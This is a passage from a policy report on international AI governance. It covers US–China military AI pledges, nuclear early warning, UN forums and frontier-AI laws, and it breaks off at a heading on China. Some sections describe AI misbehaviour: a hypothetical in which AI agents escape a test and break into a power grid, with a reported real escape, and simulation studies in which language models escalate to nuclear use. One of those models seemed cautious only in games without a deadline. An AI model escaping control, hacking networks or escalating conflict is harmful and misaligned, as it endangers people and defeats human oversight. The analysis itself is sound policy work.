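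Bessent also described two different rules. One would require people to be involved in "any" military decision. This would cover the automatic guns that both navies use to shoot down incoming missiles and make them useless, since a sailor cannot approve each shot in time. The other, that AI should not be autonomous in "major" military actions, is more plausible, but it would allow a general to approve an operation and leave drones to choose every target. The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, also asked whether one approval would cover a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

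On the day of the meeting, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, EconoTimes reported. This is consistent with wanting guardrails between the United States and China, but such guardrails would leave out every other nuclear power. These include Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and whose president, Vladimir Putin, was in Shenzhen. The three-way declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not extend the promise on human control to Russia. The declaration has no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

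The military memorandum was still unfinished in November. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that disagreements among American officials had slowed progress. Lower-level contacts had meanwhile increased. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and naval and air officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

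### From a warning to a launch order

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time satellites must detect its heat, radars must track it, software must combine the signals, officers must judge whether they are real, and a leader must decide what to do, possibly in less than ten minutes. AI could help at almost every stage before the decision, by separating missiles from background noise, estimating their targets or drafting options. It could also help find an enemy's mobile missile launchers, which would make that enemy more anxious to use them early.

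In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm because ground radar showed nothing and he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The system had misread sunlight on high clouds as the heat of launches. The Lima promise requires a person to make the final decision, as a person would have in 1983. But that night it mattered more that an officer further down the chain of command had time to doubt the system and another source to check it against.

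A calculation with invented numbers shows why that other source is so valuable. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm is about 99% likely to be false. In a severe crisis, when the chance might be one in 1,000, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. False alarms are no less likely during a crisis, but leaders would have good reason to believe them.

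If a second sensor has the same record and its errors are independent of the first's, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. If both report an attack, it is about 99% likely to be real, even on an ordinary day. But the errors are no longer independent if one AI model interprets both sets of signals. A single mistake can then produce both alarms, and the second gives the officers almost no new information. The same could happen with two models trained on the same simulated attacks, and simulations are the main training material available because nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack.

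AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Better software might distinguish sunlight on clouds from a missile launch, and faster analysis could give a leader more time to think. Automation can also reduce the pressure to fire early. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to let officers in a bunker retaliate if a strike had killed the leadership. A leader who trusts such a system can wait to see whether a warning is real, but the system might mistake an accident for a strike.

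### Deferring to the machine

An officer who formally makes the decision may still do whatever a computer recommends, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people on a simulated flight task had a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

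Military crews have made the same mistake with real weapons. In March 2003 the computer of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Nuclear warning officers have a further reason to accept an alarm. Dismissing a true one could lose the country its missiles and its government, whereas officers who pass on a false one can hope that someone higher up will catch it.

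In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most were more balanced. Training could therefore help, for instance if exercises included false alarms for officers to practise rejecting. But training would not give officers more time to decide. A state that was prepared to wait for the first explosion before retaliating would give them far more time than better software could, though its missiles and commanders would need to be able to survive the strike.

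### The General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

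Six of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons voted against the resolution, although China did not. The United States, Britain and France opposed it even though they had already promised to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution goes further than that promise. It covers whole systems, which are secret, and applies until nuclear weapons have been eliminated, a goal that none of the three is close to accepting. They probably also disliked an assembly made up mostly of countries without nuclear weapons making demands about those weapons.

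The resolution is not binding and does not provide for verification. Its wording would still be a better starting point than the Lima promise for an agreement between nuclear powers, as long as the parties count early warning as part of command. It would then cover the warning systems and communications through which an error would reach a leader.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) is the study of five models that Fujimoto and Benz describe. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each model ten times starting from a calm world, ten from an invasion and ten from a cyberattack. The models tended to build up arms, and they escalated even from the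 calm start. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. All five models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly useful as history and as a method.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents could make an action more severe than the model had chosen.

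At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none surrendered or made a concession, and threats more often provoked the rival than made it back down. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with circumstances. It was passive and won no games without a deadline, but it won 75% of games with one because it escalated sharply near the end. Testing it only in games without a deadline would have made it seem cautious.

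Payne's 95% figure does not predict how often AI in a real command system would start a nuclear war. The models worked only from a written scenario, without advisers, allies or voters, and their decisions killed no one. Their training data includes many novels and strategic studies in which crises escalate, so they may have responded to the game as another story. Offering players a long list of nuclear options also encourages them to use one. Twenty-one games among three models are too few to estimate a rate, and different instructions might have changed the results.

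The study also had no human players, so it can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed in which actions they chose and how aggressive they were.

The experiments are more relevant to an assistant that summarises a crisis for officials and suggests responses than to a chatbot that commands nuclear forces, which no government has said it would allow. The assistant could make a forceful response look normal without controlling a weapon. The effect of a deadline is the most useful finding, because armed forces can test assistants under deadlines before letting officers use them.

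### What Cold War hotlines achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. It used teletype rather than voice because written messages give translators and advisers time to avoid mistakes.

The hotline was most useful when one side did something that looked threatening and the other could not see why. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. American aircraft took off towards the fighting, where the Soviet Union had ships and allies, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain that they were only going to help the ship. The hotline could also carry false explanations. In 1979, Jimmy Carter used it to protest at the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan,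 and Leonid Brezhnev falsely replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops.

Rules of conduct probably prevented more trouble between the United States and the Soviet Union than the hotline did. In 1972 their navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships or manoeuvre dangerously close to them, and officers met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the mid-1970s. Relations were improving generally, so the agreement doesn't explain the whole decline. But captains knew exactly what it required of them, and each navy could detect most breaches.

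A warning also has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the operators.

China's record is more worrying. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats had trouble getting anyone in Beijing to take their calls. China suspended several military channels in 2022 in protest at the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan, and in 2023 its defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to treat contact as a reward for good behaviour, while Washington thinks it matters most when relations are bad. This record supports the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra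 and Murphy, 2026) for making a habit of talking before a crisis. Officials who already meet every month are more likely to answer, although their leaders can still order them not to.

### A misread cyberattack

Suppose that during a dispute over Taiwan, an American company's AI agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and break into a Chinese electricity network that also supplies a naval base. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to American servers. They can see that someone has reached the controls but don't know why. An attacker might well cut a base's power just before a war, so the navy wants to send its ships to sea. American satellites would detect the ships leaving, and commanders in Hawaii might conclude that an invasion was starting.

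A working channel could interrupt this. The company discovers the escape at three o'clock and informs the US government, which alerts Beijing within the hour. The message lists the internet addresses the agents used, the accounts they took over and the exact time the company shut them down. Chinese engineers compare these details with their own records. If all activity stopped at the stated time, the navy has a reason to keep its ships in port until morning.

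How much the message helps depends on whether a real attacker would also send it. Say Chinese officials initially see a 40% chance that the attack is deliberate. They expect the United States to send a detailed message after 80% of accidents, but also, as a cover story, in 20% of deliberate attacks. Receiving the message then lowers their estimate to 14%. If an attacker were just as likely to send it, their estimate would stay at 40%. Details that engineers can check, and that would expose a real operation, are therefore much more useful than a denial. If no message arrives, their estimate rises to 73%, so setting up a channel and then failing to use it can make a crisis worse.

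It could fail in many ways. The company may not notice the escape, or may spend a day consulting lawyers. American intelligence agencies may be inside the same network, in which case a complete list of intrusions would expose them and an incomplete one would look like a lie. Copies of the agents may be running on rented servers that US officials cannot switch off. China's automated defences might strike back within seconds, before anyone could make a phone call. And if the agents came from a freely downloadable model run by someone in a third country, neither government might know what had happened.

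The two governments could remove some of these weaknesses in advance by defining the incidents that require an alert, staffing both ends day and night, agreeing on a standard form and testing the line regularly. American law could require companies to report an escape within hours. But a standard form would not stop an attacker from lying. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a link set up for cyber incidents to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election, but Russia had already hacked Democratic Party organisations.

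### Whether promises without checks are worth having

The easiest criticism of these promises is that they require no concessions. No leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war, so Biden and Xi gave up nothing in Lima, and the Shenzhen agreement has no published text. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American group, said of the three-way declaration that "we need much more than rhetoric", according to The Korea Times. Vague promises can also do harm if politicians present them as a solution and then lose interest in a real one.

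A state has little reason to break a promise that requires no sacrifice. Human control of nuclear launch is mainly a problem of trust. Each side would rather keep people in charge, provided that it doesn't fear the other is building a faster automatic system. A public statement can help reduce that fear, and it gives officials something to cite when a general or a contractor proposes more automation. The US Congress went further in a defence law passed in December 2024, which made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. A later government would find that policy harder to drop than a summit statement.

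This argument gets weaker as the promise gets broader. Under a rule like Bessent's, as under a ban on autonomy in drone combat, armies would have a strong reason to cheat and could easily hide it. The broader promise needs definitions and verification more than the nuclear one did, but less of it has been written down. It is also easier to reinterpret, because either army could call almost any system human-controlled if an officer had approved its use at some point.

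A 2015 agreement on cyber theft gives some evidence of what an unverified promise can do. Xi and Barack Obama agreed that their governments would not steal commercial secrets through hacking. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. Most of the decline came before the agreement, however, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The United States had also threatened sanctions, and companies could often tell when hackers had stolen from them. By contrast, no one has proposed a penalty for breaking a promise about military AI, and the victims could seldom tell that anyone had broken it.

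The understandings do even less about a loss of control over advanced AI. The dialogue could spread good testing methods, and an alert about escaped agents might let the other country protect its networks in time. But the two governments have accepted no limit on what they or their companies may build. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

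The unfinished military memorandum could reduce the risk of war more than the promise in Shenzhen, even if it doesn't cover AI. If it followed the naval agreement of 1972, it would set rules for encounters between the two sides' pilots and captains, and each side could see whether the other complied. The two governments could then add rules for drones, such as a minimum distance from the other side's ships. Radar can measure that distance whether a person or software is flying the drone.

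## Separate United Nations forums for civilian and military AI

The United States and China can reach understandings on AI without consulting other countries. Most of the other 191 members of the United Nations have no frontier developer and little capacity to test the models they import. The General Assembly gives them an equal voice on AI, but diplomats there discuss civilian and military AI in separate sets of meetings, and the resolution behind each set excludes the other kind of AI. The resolutions are not legally binding.

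### How the civilian forums lost military AI

In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, and promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion of how to govern it. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of a yearbook from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

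The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summed up governments' early wishes, had no military exclusion. Nor did the operative paragraphs of the first full draft, which ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, reprinted with its comments. The exclusion appeared in June, in the second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), and its reach grew from there:

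| Version | What the text confined to the "non-military domain" |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Nothing |
| 4 June | The commitments in the Global Digital Compact |
| 24 June | The new resolution, which "focuses on" non-military AI |
| 17 July | The resolution and all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue |
| 26 August (adopted) | The same |

Under the UN draft of 24 June, the Panel's scientists could still have argued that the limit applied to the resolution and not to their research. The wording of the 17 July draft makes that argument hard to make, even though the clause is in the preamble, which normally explains a resolution instead of giving instructions.

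The planned outcome weakened over the same weeks. Under the draft of 24 June, governments would have prepared a separate resolution on AI governance. In July this became a negotiated declaration. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted without a vote as resolution 79/325, provides only for consultations on "common understandings".

### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. AP (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. Two are American and two are Chinese. Most are AI specialists, but they include the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

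The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States had let the founding resolution pass six months earlier, but its delegate now called the Panel "a significant overreach" and objected to how Guterres had selected the members.

Governments have less influence over this Panel than over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where they approve the summaries and each cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The AI Panel reports every year without needing governments to approve its text. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted closer links with governments but richer countries refused. He also points out that four members have their main jobs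 at large American technology companies. The design makes it harder for governments to tone down unwelcome findings, but easier to ignore them because they never approved them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its main warning, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Panel added that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. It also warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

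The Panel has therefore addressed the main routes to existential risk despite the non-military clause. Security is one of its seven subjects, which also include the economy and child safety. But the Panel only reviews others' research and cannot inspect companies. Its account of security also has to leave out armed forces, which have more money and more reason to use AI destructively than most criminals.

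### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres told the delegates that "an experiment is being run on our own societies", according to the UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that he later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI.

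The attendance was the meeting's main achievement. Resolution 79/325 gives the Dialogue no decision-making power, and its only formal product is a summary by the two co-chairs. The agenda is also broad, ranging from safe systems and human oversight to open-source software and shortages of computing power. Many developing countries care most about access to the technology, and a two-day annual meeting leaves little time for catastrophic risks. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

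### The military resolutions

The UN General Assembly had already passed its first resolution on military AI, Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, in December 2024. The resolution "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain", whereas the later clause excludes military AI. It covers military systems from first design through testing and sale to retirement, and affirms that international law applies throughout.

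The resolution also told Guterres to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, which the Geneva experts were already discussing. Bruun and colleagues report that only 31 states replied, compared with 73 when he asked about autonomous weapons a year earlier. These states saw benefits in accuracy, logistics and cyber defence, but worried about shorter decision times, miscalculation and weaker human control, especially where AI supports decisions to use force. In his report of June 2025, Guterres recommended a dedicated process on military AI, open to all states.

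In December 2025, the Assembly took a small step in that direction with resolution 80/58, which set up three days of informal talks. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution, but *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that its delegation now said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

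UN talks on military AI took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States stayed away. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that experts described Maven, the American software that had helped pick targets in Iran a few months earlier. Many participants thought such tools leave officers too little time for judgement. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the participants largely agreed only that more talks would be useful.

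Just Security, an American law and policy journal, saw the meeting as a possible first step towards a single UN forum on military AI, but the prospects look poor for now. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reported that in October the United States considered the UN the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence". The Trump administration uses that word for AI in general.

### Declarations outside the UN

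The United States used to prefer voluntary rules among willing countries. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries, not including China or Russia, have endorsed. Endorsing countries undertake to review new systems for legality, train the people who use them, test the systems for defined uses and keep the ability to switch them off, but each country judges its own compliance. An early version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text of November 2023 left this out.

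The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first three took place in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*).

First China and then the United States stopped endorsing the joint statements on military AI. Both countries supported the brief call to action in The Hague. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about 60 of the 96 countries present in Seoul endorsed a longer "blueprint", including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and the United States and China did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

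The 20 principles from A Coruña would have required little of the governments that declined to sign them. Digital Pakistan reported that they include human responsibility for weapons, clear lines of command, risk assessment and training. American military policy already contains much of this. A government that declines to repeat its own policy in a non-binding text is probably objecting to the forum. The signatories can still use the principles to train officers and set conditions for suppliers. The next summit is in Nairobi in April 2027.

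### One model in a hospital and a targeting cell

Suppose a company sells the same general-purpose model to a hospital and an army. The hospital uses it to summarise patients' records. The army's targeting staff use it to summarise intercepted calls and rank possible targets, which an officer then approves or rejects. The model occasionally treats two people with similar names as one person. As a result, a patient could get the wrong drug, or an officer could approve a strike on the wrong house.

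The two sets of resolutions divide the model roughly as follows:

| Part of the model's life | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | UN talks on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model | Yes | Unclear |
| The hospital summarises records | Yes | No |
| The company adapts and sells it to the army | No | Yes |
| The targeting staff rank targets | No | Yes |
| It escapes from the company's laboratory | Yes | Probably not |
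| It escapes from a military network | No | Yes |

Resolution 79/239 covers the development of AI "applied in the military domain". It is unclear whether that includes a company's training of a model, because the company may not have known at the time that an army would buy it. If the army later connected the model to drones that attacked without an officer's approval, the system would also come under the separate talks on autonomous weapons.

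If the hospital finds the fault first, researchers can publish it, the Panel can include it in a report that military delegates can read, and the Dialogue can discuss better tests. Information is much less likely to pass from the military to civilians. An army that found the fault would probably classify it, and even if it published the details, the Panel could not discuss how the fault affected targeting. The hospital would have to learn about the fault from the company.

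The UN Security Council can discuss both civilian and military AI and, unlike the General Assembly, can make binding decisions. But any of its five permanent members, including the United States, Russia and China, can veto them. At the Council's debate on AI in September 2025, the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected all attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Assembly launched the Global Dialogue the next day without discussing military AI. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that when the Council took up AI again a year later, China called for limits and close cooperation, and the United States again opposed global governance.

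### Was the split worth it?

The case for the split is that it let the Assembly create the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus. The United States and Russia opposed a mild resolution on military AI a few months later, so they would probably have resisted a Panel with the right to study their armed forces. Russia prefers to discuss military AI in the UN's Disarmament Commission, which can act only by consensus. Secrecy is another reason, since a scientific panel could say little about targeting software it was not allowed to see. Diplomats who specialise in the law of war are also better able to discuss that software than officials who work on schools and broadband.

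But the consensus was brief, as the American vote against the Panel's members showed. Leaving out military AI does not guarantee agreement either. In November 2026 an Assembly committee passed a Russian resolution on AI that expressly excluded military uses, but only by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. CNews reported that Western countries objected mainly to its passages on sharing technology. The 2025 resolution on military AI had won 167 votes. Most governments are willing to discuss military AI at the UN, and the opponents are few but powerful. The clause therefore mainly kept a few military powers from objecting. The Assembly could have outvoted them, but they might have ignored the result.

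Critics object that a single product can fall on both sides of the line between civilian and military AI. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned during the negotiations, before the clause was final, that the exclusion could remove many dual-use systems from discussion. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar who worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, describes a wider division among experts, with separate communities for everyday civilian AI, military AI and the risks of advanced AI. He thinks the most serious gap is the lack of agreed red lines for AI that people could not control or contain.

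The split also makes it harder to bargain over the race to build superintelligence. A government may hurry to build it because it fears military defeat. Delegates can discuss that fear only at the military talks and the safety of the civilian project only at the Dialogue, so neither group could offer restraint in training models in return for restraint in using them. The UN is an unlikely place for the United States and China to strike such a bargain, so the split has probably done little harm so far. It would matter more if they wanted other countries to join an agreement they had already made.

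Governments could reduce the separation between the civilian and military forums without merging them. The Panel could write about problems that arise whatever a model is used for, such as invented facts or excessive trust by users, and the organisers of the military talks could put those findings on their agenda. The Assembly can also reconsider the terms of both civilian bodies in its 2027–28 session.

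### The Paris Call

Some governments and companies have moved ahead in a smaller group. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered political leaders, researchers and the heads of several AI companies, some by video, and they issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists its main commitments. Governments and developers agreed to create a common method for evaluating advanced models, with special attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository and strengthen alerts about serious incidents. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts test their models and to build in ways of shutting the models down.

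This is more specific about catastrophic risk than anything the Assembly has adopted. It also partly avoids the division between civilian and military AI, since an evaluation of the underlying model is useful to both kinds of buyer. In the example, a good test could reveal the confusion of names before either customer received the software. But none of the reported commitments covers how armed forces use AI, and none requires a developer to withhold a model that performs badly in testing.

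Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. The American Treasury Secretary attended, but neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that, according to Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November. It also reported that he wants countries to make acceptance of the principles a condition for access to their markets. That would give the Call some force, because companies that ignored it could lose customers.

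### The request from Barbados

Guterres made a broader request at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. According to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, he asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent oversight, within a year. In a joint call with the hosts, he asked governments only to "begin discussions".

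The framework would connect national systems without replacing them. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), countries would use comparable tests and common terms, and share lessons from serious incidents. Many countries could currently do little in response to an alert. Rich countries have about 500 incident response teams and poor countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres has proposed a fund for training and equipment, with an initial target of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung found that the declaration named no donors.

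It also found no sign of support from Washington or Beijing, and reported that the summit had not addressed military AI. Guterres nevertheless repeated his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The consultations planned around the second Global Dialogue are the obvious place to negotiate it, but resolution 79/325 would limit them to civilian AI.

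Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants her country to buy AI systems only if it has the right to switch them off, a condition that does not depend on such negotiations. A country of fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power with a frontier AI company, but governments that bought together would have more. They could demand the same right for the AI used in both their hospitals and their armies.

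## Laws for civilian AI and their military exemptions

The framework that Guterres requested in Barbados would connect national rules, and several governments have already written such rules. The European Union and three American states have laws aimed at catastrophes from frontier models. Companies that break these laws can face large fines or lawsuits, but all of the laws wholly or partly exempt military use.

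### European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others, such as software that screens job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the Union, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example model with 100 billion adjustable values would fall just short, at 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

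The developer of a larger model must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. Its other duties are to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes these duties in more detail and lists risks for companies to examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

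These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules on high-risk uses to December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. It did not postpone the systemic-risk duties, the National Law Review noted.

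The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries, and it exists mainly because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers a system sold to both hospitals and armies, and it covers a military system if the police start using it.

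The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but can choose how to deal with private companies. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence" and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, provided these respect international law. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members, and had not received them a year after it opened. Even if many more countries ratified it, the convention would do little to prevent extinction or war, because it sets no specific duties for frontier developers.

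### Three American states

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it became the model for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold. Only a handful of models exceed the state threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

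| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Same | Same |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
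| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

The New York and Illinois fines come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's reporting deadline comes from the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed.

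A safety framework is a company's own plan for judging when a model has become dangerous and what protections to add. SB 53 requires the company to follow its plan and not to mislead anyone about it, but lets the company decide how strict the plan is. The company may also weaken the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, for example, weakened its safety policy by removing a pledge to pause. The text of SB 53 in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. To meet the definition, the incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Every three months,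 large developers also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

California's legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and dropped the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of internal models. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, and the EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion.

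*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends the light approach as a way to gather evidence. If lawmakers regulate too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public unprotected. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own precautions and gives officials some means of checking them, though those means were weak in the law's first year. Illinois's audits are the biggest improvement, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from self-reporting to outside checks. Under the Senate's version, the auditor sees unredacted documents, has no financial stake in the company and receives the same fee whatever it finds, although the company still chooses its auditor.

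Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that all three laws exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A state could hardly regulate the Pentagon anyway, because federal law overrides state law.

### China's rules

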